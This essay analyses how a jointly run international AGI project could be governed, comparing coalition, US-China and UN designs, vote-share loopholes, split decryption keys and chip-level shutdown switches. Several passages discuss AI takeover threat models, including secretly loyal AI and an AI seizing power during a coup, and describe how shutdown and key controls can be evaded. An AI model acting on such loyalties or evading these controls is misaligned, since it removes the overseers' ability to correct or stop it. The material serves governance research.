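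A world democracy would give everyone a say, but Buchanan and Keohane doubt that one is possible in the foreseeable future. Besides elections, it would need people around the world to discuss common problems with one another and broadly agree on which ones to decide together.

They propose a more complicated standard. The institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should follow its own rules, do more good than any feasible alternative, and not persistently violate basic human rights. Outsiders also need enough information to check all this, and some way to challenge the institution's goals and the choice of whom it answers to.

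The last requirement may be the most important one for an AGI project. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An AGI project could likewise account for all its spending to the US government without being accountable to Nigeria at all. Any assessment of a project's accountability should therefore consider whom it is accountable to.

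They would presume an institution illegitimate if it kept withholding information, and they compare it to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it. This standard would be awkward for an AGI project, which would have good reasons to hide its model weights and some of its methods. But the project could still publish its decisions, the reasons for them and most of its safety tests, and let outside inspectors see the rest.

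Their standard may also be too lenient. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally cannot coerce anyone and depend on the consent of states. A project that might one day overpower its own members should meet at least the standards people apply to governments.

### The fear of a world state

In the 1790s Immanuel Kant wanted an end to war but feared that a single world state would bring "the most fearful despotism". *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) explains that Kant considered a government despotic if the same people make the laws and carry them out, because they can then change any law that gets in their way. The number of rulers doesn't matter, so a democracy can be despotic and a monarchy need not be. By this definition, an AGI project would be despotic if one board set the limits on everyone's AI, ran the laboratory and punished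 violators, however many countries had seats on the board.

Fang argues that Kant saw a greater danger in a world state than in an ordinary one. A king with strong neighbours needs a thriving economy to keep up with them, so he has to leave merchants and manufacturers some freedom. That freedom makes people richer, but also better informed and harder to oppress. A world ruler would have no neighbours, and so less reason to allow this freedom. People might also stop paying attention to public affairs because they would be so remote from their lives.

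Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant's warning is about a union of states created by force. If she is right, Kant's objection would not apply to a project that countries joined freely, though it would on Fang's reading.

The argument Fang finds in Kant's work becomes stronger with AGI, whether or not Kant intended it. Forethought speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy. Rulers have often had to tolerate their subjects partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A project that could use machines for all of this would lose one more reason to treat people well.

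*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses a more neutral word, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could contain people with very different ways of life. An AGI project that only enforced a limit on training runs would not be a singleton, since it could not tax anyone. It could become one if AGI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

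Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and other failures of coordination, but that its mistakes would be unusually hard to correct. When an ordinary country is badly run, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere that works better. These remedies would not exist under a singleton that governed the whole world. Good surveillance might also let a singleton last forever. A well-meaning singleton could reduce the danger by preserving a variety of societies, but only for as long as it remained willing to do so.

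The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security requires avoiding both anarchy, which leaves states free to fight one another, and hierarchy, which lets one state rule the rest. His alternative is "negarchy", which a review for the Carnegie Council describes as order that comes mainly from mutual restraints. He concludes that the world now needs a government of this kind. For an AGI project, this would mean giving members ways to block one another, rather than trusting a good leader or a large majority.

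Deudney's historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, which *The Philadelphian system* (2009) presents as a union that was neither an anarchy nor a hierarchy. But by 1861 nearly four million people in the Union were slaves, and it took a civil war to free them. The union's restraints protected the states from one another but left slaves, Pettit's clearest case of domination, at the mercy of their owners. A joint AGI project could similarly protect the American and Chinese governments from each other without protecting anyone from their own government.

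### Four imaginary regimes

The table applies the five complaints to some simplified cases.

| Case | Who decides? | Can the people affected remove them? | Can they contest or refuse decisions? | Is the power limited to certain subjects? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind sole ruler | One person | No | Only if the ruler lets them | No | Perhaps when the ruler dies |
| An elected world assembly with no exit | Representatives of all adults | Yes, if enough voters agree | In court, if judges are independent, but nobody can leave | Only if courts enforce limits | With difficulty, since no rival state remains |
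| A club of democracies that rules outsiders | Representatives of the members' citizens | Members' citizens can, outsiders cannot | Outsiders can while the club still needs something from them | Depends on the club's charter | Members can, outsiders probably cannot |
| A body with a monopoly on one technology and no other power | Whoever runs it | Depends on who appoints them | They can refuse if they have a substitute | Yes, at least on paper | Yes, while others could still build the technology |

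The kind ruler is the easiest case to judge. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, accepts that a benevolent despot might protect citizens very well from one another, but they would all still depend on the despot's continuing goodwill. They would not be free in Pettit's sense, which requires that their freedom survive a change of heart by the powerful. People might reasonably prefer this ruler to a corrupt parliament because they would be treated better, even though they would be no freer.

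The world assembly does much better, because voters can throw out its members. But a permanent minority might lose every vote. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose work Pettit discusses, defines formally equal influence as an equal chance of casting the deciding vote if every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely, which he admits is unrealistic. A group that makes up 10% of the world could have equal influence by this definition and never get its way. Its members couldn't move abroad, as some might in an ordinary democracy, so they would have to rely on courts or on limits to what the assembly may decide. Pettit leaves open whether a world state could still protect freedom better than many separate states do.

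The club of democracies is closest to what Forethought proposes. The club's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This is a good argument if the main worry is that a few people will impose their own peculiar values on the future. It is much less reassuring to someone in Indonesia, who would have no vote in any of the nine countries and so could not remove their governments, just as they could not remove a dictator.

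Forethought also argues that admitting more countries might make the project more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, only 31% did. If those attitudes affected how governments voted, excluding some countries could protect everyone, including the people in those countries. But 31% is not negligible, and people's views on how their own country should be governed are weak evidence of how its government would vote on an international board.

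Philosophers disagree about whether a club of democracies may rule authoritarian countries for their citizens' benefit. Pettit would protect states from the power of other states and international agencies only if they represent their citizens. Gädeke replies in *The Domination of States* that dominating an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because it takes away their power to decide how to constitute their own state. On this view, increasing individuals' freedom could not justify the domination, and the club could not excuse its power over China by pointing out that Chinese citizens have no real vote at home.

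How alarming a monopoly on one technology is depends on what that technology can do. The international authority that American officials proposed in 1946 would have owned the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, but people could have gone on burning coal and governing themselves. A charter that restricted an AGI project to AI would restrict it very little, because AGI could do nearly all valuable cognitive work, including the work of soldiers, lawyers and propagandists. A monopoly only on AI that does AI research would be narrower, as long as outsiders could use other advanced systems and the project could not use its own AI to take over everything else.

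### Tests for a real project

The following tests can be applied to a draft charter:

- How many people with different interests have to agree before the project acts, and can any one member pass a decision alone?
- Could the people affected, including those outside the member countries, replace leaders who wanted to stay?
- Can someone who loses a decision find out the reasons, appeal to a body the project does not control, or refuse without ruining themselves?
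- Which subjects are off limits, and who could stop the project if it ignored those limits?
- If the project turned out badly in twenty years, who would still have the means to end it?

These questions are best answered by imagining that the project has already built AGI and its leaders have become hostile. Many designs would pass if judged at the signing, when every member still had its own chips and researchers.

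A project can do better or worse on each test, so it can be more or less dictatorial. A board of nine is better than one person and worse than a parliament. A right of appeal that takes five years is better than none. Similarly, Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to rule is stronger the more of their main criteria for legitimacy it meets, and the more fully it meets them.

One arrangement is clearly less dictatorial than another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which tests matter most. For example, a permanent world assembly would represent far more people than a club of democracies whose powers really will expire after ten years, but the club would be easier to end. Someone who mainly fears a permanent mistake might choose the club, while someone who would have no vote in it might choose the assembly.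 Joint control may well pass more of the tests than control by one person, but that would not settle every comparison between a joint project and its alternatives.

A single rule can make a project less dictatorial in one way and more so in another. Forethought recommends fixing each country's share of the votes so that no government could outvote everyone else by using AGI to raise enormous numbers of children or create digital citizens. But it acknowledges that fixed shares would represent people less and less fairly as populations changed. The countries with too many votes would also have the least reason to change the shares.

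## Whether joint control is less dictatorial than control by one actor

A board of several governments seems less dictatorial than a single ruler, because its members can stop one another. Forethought develops this idea in *AGI and World Government*, for a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice. The argument is roughly this:

1. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
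2. The project's governing board would control the AI and whatever the AI went on to build.
3. If several governments shared control of the board, they would oppose any attempt by one of them to seize power.
4. Joint control therefore makes it less likely that the project becomes an autocracy.

Forethought holds this view weakly. It argues only that taking the scenario seriously makes joint control more attractive, and leaves open whether joint control is best overall.

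### Could the first project dominate the world?

Perhaps no project could establish a world dictatorship if bottlenecks slow AI down or competitors soon catch up. But nobody can yet rule out a very fast and long intelligence explosion, and even a modest chance of a permanent world dictatorship is worth planning for.

A bigger difficulty is that a joint project may be more likely to gain the power to dominate the world than a company or a single country, because it would have more money and most of the chip supply chain on its side. If joining forces tripled the chance that someone gained this power, sharing control would have to cut the chance of that power being abused to a third to leave the overall risk unchanged.

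### Would the board control the AI?

Forethought assumes that engineers will know how to make AI follow its specification. If they don't, it hardly matters who sits on the board.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the people who train an AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves. Under Forethought's plan, companies would train the AI under contract, so a chief executive might gain control of the project while nine governments thought they were running it. The governments could hire their own testers, but those testers would have to be good enough to find a loyalty that experts had hidden.

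One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that an attempted coup would make it easier for AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily ask other people to check it. If so, making a human takeover harder also gives some protection against an AI takeover.

The board could also have less control than Forethought fears. Members could agree at the start on a specification that requires the AGI to refuse certain orders from anyone, including the board. Forethought's draft treaty partly does this by ruling out loyalty to one country or person, although a large enough majority of members could amend the treaty.

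### Would governments block one another?

Forethought expects each government to demand checks because it fears being at the mercy of the others. Forethought also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want this than one picked at random.

The point about the median leader doesn't work for ordinary decisions under Forethought's own plan. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so the median vote would always be American. The point works better for major decisions, which also need the agreement of six of the nine founding members.

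Suppose that each of the nine has a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, that these chances are independent, and that six must collude to seize the project. There are 84 possible groups of six. The chance that all six in a particular group turn authoritarian while the other three do not is:

0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.00007%

Multiplying by 84 gives 0.0061%. Adding the cases where seven, eight or nine members turn authoritarian brings the total to 0.0064%, or about one in 16,000. A project controlled by just one of these governments would have a 10% risk, so joint control seems to make a takeover more than 1,500 times less likely.

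Most of that protection is easy to lose, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Six of nine must collude, and their risks are independent | 0.006% |
| The same, but members tend to turn authoritarian together | 2.4% |
| An authoritarian host can pressure the others, who each have an even chance of giving in | 3.6% |
| The host can seize the machines alone | 10% |
| Any member can seize the project alone | 61% |

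More members make the project safer only if they have to act together. In the last two rows, unlike the others, the plotters don't need any partners. If the host state can send soldiers into the data centres and run the AI itself, the other members' votes can't stop it. If every member has a complete copy of the model and enough chips to run it, one bad government among nine can carry out a plot alone.

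The second row allows for correlation, since countries may turn authoritarian for the same reasons, such as a war, a depression or a political movement that spreads across borders. The calculation assumes a 5% chance of a bad period in which each member has a 60% chance of turning authoritarian. At other times the chance is about 7%, so each member's overall risk is still 10%. But the risk that at least six turn authoritarian together is almost 400 times higher than before. If all nine always turned authoritarian together, that risk would be 10%, the same as for a single member.

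Some evidence suggests that democratic decline comes in waves. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The United States and Britain were new to the list, according to Democracy Without Borders. University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) includes Canada among Australia's allies affected by backsliding. The United States, Britain and Canada would all be founding members of Forethought's project.

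None of the nine governments has become a dictatorship. Nord and colleagues consider American elections largely unaffected so far, but for the first time in over 50 years they do not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. By their measure, the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025. These scores depend on expert judgement, so the exact size of the fall is debatable, but treating the nine governments as independent safeguards would still be unwise.

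Pressure from the strongest member could have a similar effect. Most of the founding members rely on American military protection. If the United States turned authoritarian and each of the other eight had an even chance of giving in to its pressure, there would be a 36% chance that at least five did. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that the United States turned authoritarian gives an overall chance of 3.6%. The other governments could remain democratic at home and still help an autocrat take over, perhaps in return for a promise to leave them alone.

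Forethought's illustration gives each leader a 20% chance of wanting autocracy and multiplies together the chances for all the countries that would have to take part, which gives 0.16% for four countries. This is correct if four particular countries must all agree. But if any four members of a nine-member project could seize it, the chance would be 8.6%, because there are many more possible groups of plotters.

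All these inputs are invented, so the results are not forecasts. But they suggest that a project's designers should worry more about whether the host could ignore the other eight members than about adding a tenth.

### A chief executive, a company board or one government

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and many of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection, because a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems that always obey. A small group could also keep others from using the most powerful AI for planning and hacking.

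A chief executive with sole control of AGI would be the most dictatorial of the alternatives. Nobody outside the company chose the executive, and employees who objected would have less influence if AI could replace them. But a government with an army could take over the company.

A company board can in principle dismiss the chief executive, but it may be unable to enforce the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because the company needed its staff. A company whose AI did its research would need them much less, so its board and chief executive would have to settle such a dispute without them. Forethought also points out that company boards have not been designed or tested for governing political power. A board that did keep control would mainly answer to large shareholders.

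It is much less clear that joint control would be less dictatorial than control by an elected government. Americans can vote out their president, but with an international project they could vote out only the government that fills one seat on its board. National courts and newspapers also scrutinise governments more closely than most international organisations. A joint project could therefore reduce Americans' control over AGI even if it made a dictatorship less likely.

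The main advantage of joint control is that a president can't dismiss foreign governments. Belfield points out that a national project could be misused to undermine democracy. A president who won over the legislature, the courts and the army might face no further resistance at home. In a joint project, the president would also have to overcome officials in partner countries such as Germany and Japan, who don't depend on the president for their jobs.

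Forethought concedes that a government-led project might concentrate power more than private development would, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. This is one of its main hesitations about its own plan, along with bureaucracy and bad decisions. Joint control looks better than a national project if the partners can actually stop the host, but it may not be better than several companies under a government that regulates them well.

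### One ruler, millions of people or everyone

Forethought claims that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than moving from there to eight billion. This depends on counting in orders of magnitude, which gives every tenfold increase the same value. By this standard, replacing a dictator with a junta of ten would be as big an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to the whole world. Few people would accept this as a measure of fairness. If we count the people who gain a say instead, going from the nine founding countries to the whole world is a much bigger step than going from one ruler to those nine countries, because it would add more than seven billion people.

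Forethought, though, is mainly interested in the diversity of moral views among the people in charge. It thinks a good future needs many moral outlooks, and compromises between them, because then at least some of the people deciding will have thought carefully about what is right. This makes the claim more plausible, since one ruler might have a terrible blind spot, while a hundred million people will share far fewer, and adding another billion may make little difference.

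But diversity depends on who has a say as well as how many people do. A thousand people picked at random from the whole world might hold a wider range of views than the 760 million people in nine rich countries. For example, about 15% of the world's population is Hindu, compared with less than 1% of the founding countries' population. Adding a small group picked to reflect the world could therefore increase diversity more than adding another hundred million Americans.

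Representing people also doesn't necessarily put them in charge. Nine governments would make the decisions, and their voters might hear little about those decisions, especially if the work was secret. If the governments stopped listening to voters, a few dozen people would hold power instead of one.

Forethought also observes that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent most of the beings whose lives are at stake, since most are future people, animals or digital minds. But this is a poor reason to exclude people who are alive now and can say what they want. Excluding them could also leave future people less well represented, since future Indonesians, for example, will probably have more in common with today's Indonesians than with today's Canadians.

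### What the survey found

Forethought argues against including every country, citing survey evidence that support for rule by a strong leader or the army was 64% across 24 countries but only 31% in the project's likely members.

The original source, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), contains no 64% figure. Pew reports an overall figure of 31%, which is the median of all 24 countries, not the share in the likely members.

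Forethought's figures are probably averages weighted by population. If so, India, where 85% of people approved of at least one of the two systems, accounts for more than 40% of the weight in the larger group. Pew's longer report, *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024), gives each country's support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts, so readers can see how much India's weight matters. The table leaves out support for military rule. The likely members are the nine founders except New Zealand, which Pew didn't survey.

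| Group | Median country | Average weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 countries | 26% | 48% |
| The same without India | 25% | 34% |
| Eight likely members | 23% | 26% |

The typical likely member is therefore only slightly less supportive of strong leaders than the typical country in the survey. The gap is large only when answers are weighted by population, and most of it disappears without India. The United States, which would have more votes than all the other members combined, is at the median, with 26%.

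Opinion can also change quickly. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) describes surveys in which more Democrats than Republicans favoured such leaders in 2023, under a Democratic president. By 2025, with a Republican in office, support among Republicans had grown. A survey from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about who would protect democracy in 2035.

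Pew also didn't survey China or Russia, so its results can't show what a worldwide project would be like. The types of government in the world are better evidence, and they support Forethought's worry more than the survey does. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and find that 74% of people live in autocracies. Autocracies would have a majority whether each country had one vote or votes were allocated by population.

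### The people outside the coalition

Probably the best objection to Forethought's argument is that a coalition might be a dictatorship to everyone outside it, even if its members governed themselves perfectly. The founding governments could completely restrain one another and still agree among themselves on how to treat a country outside the coalition, such as Nigeria.

Governments have cooperated before at the expense of people they excluded. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules helped keep the peace among colonial powers, but no Africans took part, and the agreement made it easier to divide the continent. Democracy at home did not prevent colonial rule either. British women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, but Britain ruled India without its people's consent until 1947.

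Forethought calls its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Its proposed project would promise countries in good standing profits, access to AI and a fair share of newly valuable resources.

These promises would be valuable if the project kept them. But the members alone would decide whether a country was in good standing, so they could decide that it no longer deserved what it had been promised. The draft treaty doesn't define a fair share of resources or give outsiders a court where they could complain. Outsiders would have given up training the most powerful AI themselves, so they would become more dependent on the coalition's goodwill as the coalition came to need them less.

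For someone in an excluded country, a coalition could be worse than an American project. A country that falls out with the United States today can turn to Europe or Japan for trade and technology. If the United States, Europe and Japan all belonged to one project, that country would have fewer alternatives. But allies might argue for better treatment of outsiders, as some European governments do when they disagree with American foreign policy. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, though the allies would have little influence over decisions that the United States could make alone.

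Defenders of a coalition can reply that the realistic alternative is an American monopoly in which foreigners have no vote. If so, a coalition might still be better for most people, because its members would be less likely to fall under one autocrat. This reply justifies a coalition only as the better of two bad options, and only if pushing for a larger coalition would fail.

Democratic representation also doesn't explain the choice of founders. Denmark, Sweden and Norway score highest on the democracy index that Nord and colleagues use, but none is on Forethought's list. Forethought chose its nine countries because they already share intelligence or help to make chips. The Danes could buy shares and gain some votes later, but they would have no say in the founding terms, even though their government represents them.

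### Whether to include authoritarian governments

Many countries outside the coalition are autocracies, and there are good reasons not to give them power over AGI. Their governments often don't speak for their citizens. They might vote for AI that helps them watch and punish critics, or block a rule against such AI. Forethought expects democratic governments to reflect more on moral questions and to be more willing to compromise. It would give authoritarian countries generous benefits but very little formal power.

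Excluding countries such as China from the project is also dangerous, because a government that fears domination may race to build AGI itself, steal the model weights or attack the data centres. A promise to share the benefits might not reassure China, because payments would be easier to take away than a vote on the project's board.

An authoritarian member might also be a more reliable check on the United States than an ally. Canada and Japan depend heavily on the United States, while China has its own army, nuclear weapons, and strong reasons to resist American control. In the example of nine members, China's opposition to the United States is an advantage because a safeguard is useful if it does not fail at the same time as the others.

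China's government would still do little to protect anyone's freedom but its own. It would probably oppose an American dictatorship over China, but it might not object to two dictatorships that divided the world between them. Including a rival government makes it harder for one state to take control of everything, but it doesn't make either state treat people better.

This problem may be partly avoidable, because a government doesn't need equal power over every decision. China could have a veto over any military use of the AI, or any attempt to turn it against a member, without having a say in whether foreign newspapers may use it. This would protect China from attack while limiting its power over other people. The two countries might not agree to this, since the United States might think the veto gives China too much power and China might want more.

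### Three kinds of joint project

The table compares Forethought's coalition with a project run equally by the United States and China and with one led by the United Nations. It assumes that the United Nations would keep the Security Council's vetoes.

| | Coalition of nine | United States and China | Led by the United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of the governing countries | About 760 million | About 1.75 billion | Nearly everyone |
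| Risk of deadlock | Low for ordinary decisions, higher for major ones | High, since either could refuse | High, since any of five governments could refuse |
| Power of authoritarian governments | None among the founders as long as they stay democratic | Half | Vetoes for China and Russia, and a majority in any vote of all countries |
| Main danger to outsiders | Allied governments agree to dominate them | Two governments divide the world between them | Few formal outsiders, but many people have no say in their own governments |

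The joint American and Chinese project covers more than twice as many people as the coalition, but only about 340 million of them can vote out the government that represents them. By that measure the coalition is more inclusive. Neither includes people in the other 190 or so countries. The two superpowers would each have good reason to stop the other from seizing power, but if they agreed to seize it together, no third government would be strong enough to stop them.

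A project led by the United Nations would formally include the most countries. It would also be harder for any one state to capture, because the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia could each veto its decisions. But any of the five could also use its veto to paralyse the project, and might demand favours in return for its consent. China and Russia would have a permanent say over AI in countries whose people had never chosen either government.

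The harm a deadlock does depends on what happens by default when members disagree. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to prevent superintelligence, some changes made by the technical body lapse unless the council of governments approves them, and every council member has a veto. One member could therefore make an urgently needed rule expire. An AGI project could instead forbid training a stronger model until the members agree. A deadlock would then delay AGI, which is fairly safe if no rival is about to finish. But if powerful AI were already running and something went wrong, the people operating it might have to decide what to do while the governments argued.

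Of the three, the coalition seems best at avoiding paralysis and keeping authoritarian governments out, and worst at including the rest of the world. Its risk of deadlock is low largely because the United States would decide most things alone, which also makes it a weak check on the United States. The joint American and Chinese project would restrain the United States much better, but would give half the power to an autocracy. A project led by the United Nations might be the fairest to countries, though not necessarily to people.

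A wider coalition could avoid some of these faults. The world's 87 democracies have about 2.2 billion people, nearly three times the population of Forethought's nine founding countries. Admitting all of them would bring in countries from every inhabited continent without giving a vote to any present autocracy, but would still exclude nearly three-quarters of humanity. There would also be more governments to persuade, and the United States would have to give up some of its votes for the newcomers to have any real influence.

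## How votes, keys and shutdown switches would limit the project

Intelsat for AGI, Forethought's proposed coalition project, is the most detailed of the designs, and its rules would work like a constitution. Members would vote on what the project does. Split keys and shutdown switches would make it harder for a member to ignore the votes, and a model specification would specify whom the AI must not serve. These limits might keep one government from seizing the project before it reaches superintelligence, but restraining a government that already had superintelligence would be much harder.

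### How the votes add up

Votes in the project would match equity. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders together would hold 15%, and countries in good standing would hold 10%. Later buyers could take the remaining 23% in stages, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Under Forethought's plan, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty at the end of the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes.

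The treaty's rule could let the United States make major decisions alone as well. Assume that companies buy the whole 23%, that countries in good standing can vote, and that the quota is two-thirds of the equity that carries votes. That equity comes to 77 points, and the United States has 52 of them:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States' 52% is just over two-thirds of the votes, so nobody else would have to agree to a major decision. This is true even before anyone buys any of the 23%, as long as unsold equity doesn't count. But if the quota is two-thirds of all equity, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of the 66.7% it needs. The treaty's phrase, "vote share", suggests that only votes count. Forethought probably didn't intend to let the United States decide alone, because it wants major decisions to place real constraints on American power.

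The table counts only equity that carries votes.

| Who has bought the 23% | American share of the votes | Extra points the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only companies | 67.5% | None |
| Countries 1 point, companies 22 | 66.7% | None |
| Countries 10 points, companies 13 | 59.8% | 6 |
| Countries all 23 points | 52% | 14.7 |

Once other countries own more than 1 of the 23 points, the United States needs at least one partner, though at first a very small one would be enough. Countries in good standing may not be able to vote, because the treaty lists influence only among the benefits of full membership. If they can't, the loophole is bigger. The United States would start with 77.6% of the votes and could act alone until other countries had bought more than 11 points.

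Even without the loophole, the treaty's rule gives the allies little protection. If China bought the whole 23%, it and the United States would have 75% of the votes. They could then pass any major decision, including an amendment to the treaty, even if the other eight founders all opposed it. Under the rule in the main plan, any four founders could stop them. Japan or Germany would therefore gain more from getting the founders' test into the treaty than from a few extra percentage points of equity.

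The United States would have a veto over major decisions under either rule. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the other members could never vote to enforce them against the United States. An obvious remedy is to bar members from voting on their own case.

The effect of the voting rules would also depend on which decisions count as major. The treaty's list includes choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the model specification, deploying a model and releasing its weights. It leaves out the budget, the choice of director and changes to the compute threshold. A safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes would govern development, but its contents are undecided.

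The meaning of "deploying" is especially important. It could cover only selling a model to the public, or it could also cover using the model for AI research inside the project, which would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. If an ordinary vote settled the meaning, the United States could choose the one it preferred. The founders would do better to define the word in the treaty and let an independent court settle disputes.

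Better voting rules would still restrain only a member that chose to obey them. If the United States lost a vote and used the AI anyway, the other members would need some way to stop the machines.

### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing the decryption key among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock the weights. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another Forethought posting of the plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to divide the key.

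The method hides a secret number in a line or curve. If any two founders should be able to recover the number 7, a computer can draw a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each founder one point on it. The first gets 10, the second 13, and so on. Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7. One point is useless by itself, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders, the computer uses a more flexible curve:

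y = key + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵

Six points determine this curve. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five founders who pool their points still learn nothing about the key.

Any four founders could block the unlocking by withholding their shares. But six could unlock the weights without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six. The allies would therefore have a power through the key that they lack in the votes, and they might be able to use it, since half of the project's computing power would be in their countries. The United States would probably insist that nobody could unlock the weights without its share. It could then veto any unlocking, but four allies together could still block one too.

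A split key protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once the founders had unlocked a model for a data centre in Texas, the American government could send in soldiers and copy it. A government planning a takeover would vote to unlock the model and wait until it was running before seizing it.

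In principle, several countries could run a model together without any of them seeing the weights. Each would hold a fragment of the weights that looks meaningless on its own, and they would exchange messages at every step of the calculation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use this and related methods to protect a model or its users' data. The largest model anyone had tested with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, while leading commercial models have more than a trillion. Das and colleagues project that a model with about 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Even at one minute per token, a 500-word answer would take almost 12 hours, which is too slow for an AGI to be useful for most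 purposes.

Chip makers sell a more practical form of protection, a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the design doesn't protect against someone with physical access, so users must trust whoever houses the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which researchers fitted a device between a computer's memory and its slot and extracted secrets. Guards at a data centre can keep such devices out, but they would be little help if the host government ordered one installed.

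Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, a tamper-resistant module that would store the weights and run the model without ever releasing them. They think it could support commitments among several countries. But it is probably several years from being ready, and it would only run finished models. It would not protect weights during training, when they change constantly. During an intelligence explosion, when the weights would be most dangerous, they would also be most exposed, because the project would be training new models all the time.

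The split key could protect only the copies still in storage, because a government that already had a superintelligence running would not need the other founders' key shares.

### Switches that turn the machines off

Forethought would also give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to shutdown switches in the project's data centres. If the United States seized the data centres after the project built AGI, Canada or the Netherlands could turn the machines off.

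But each of the nine governments could also misuse its switch. A leader might shut the project down to win a trade dispute, or hackers might get hold of the controls. If each founder has a 2% chance of such misuse in a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one switch stops the project for a bad reason is:

1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 17%

Over five years it is 60%. A founder could also use the threat of a shutdown to extract favours.

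The founders could reduce this risk by requiring more than one of them to act. The table covers a case where one founder seizes the machines and each of the other eight has a 50% chance of being willing and able to respond.

| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance of stopping the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 99.6% |
| Two | 1.3% | 96% |
| Three | 0.06% | 86% |
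| Six | Almost none | 14% |

Requiring two founders to agree to a shutdown, rather than one, would make misuse about 13 times less likely and hardly weaken the defence. Requiring six, as the key does, would make the switches nearly useless. The inputs to these estimates are invented, and all eight founders might give in to the same American pressure. Even so, requiring two or three looks much better than requiring one or six. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also recommends that no government be able to shut down chips alone, since it might do so to suppress competitors or for other political reasons.

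Building a shutdown switch that works during a takeover is difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes a project under the American government, would cut the data centres off from outside networks to keep thieves out. This rules out shutting them down remotely, so even the president would have to send the order to a designated member of staff. In a joint project, American soldiers might already have removed that person from the building by the time Japan's prime minister called to order a shutdown.

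Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids this problem by making the chips stop unless someone keeps authorising them. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, which would work as follows:

1. The circuit starts with no permission to run and produces a random number.
2. The authorities sign a licence for that number with a secret key.
3. The circuit checks the signature and allows a fixed amount of computation.
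4. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops doing some essential job, such as routing data, until a new licence arrives.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The method could work in a data centre with no outside connection, because couriers could carry the licences in on storage devices if necessary.

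The founders could require six signatures on each licence. A member that seized the machines would then need five of the other eight to keep signing. If each had an even chance of refusing, the chips would have a 64% chance of stopping. But an honest disagreement among the founders could also stop the chips. And if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

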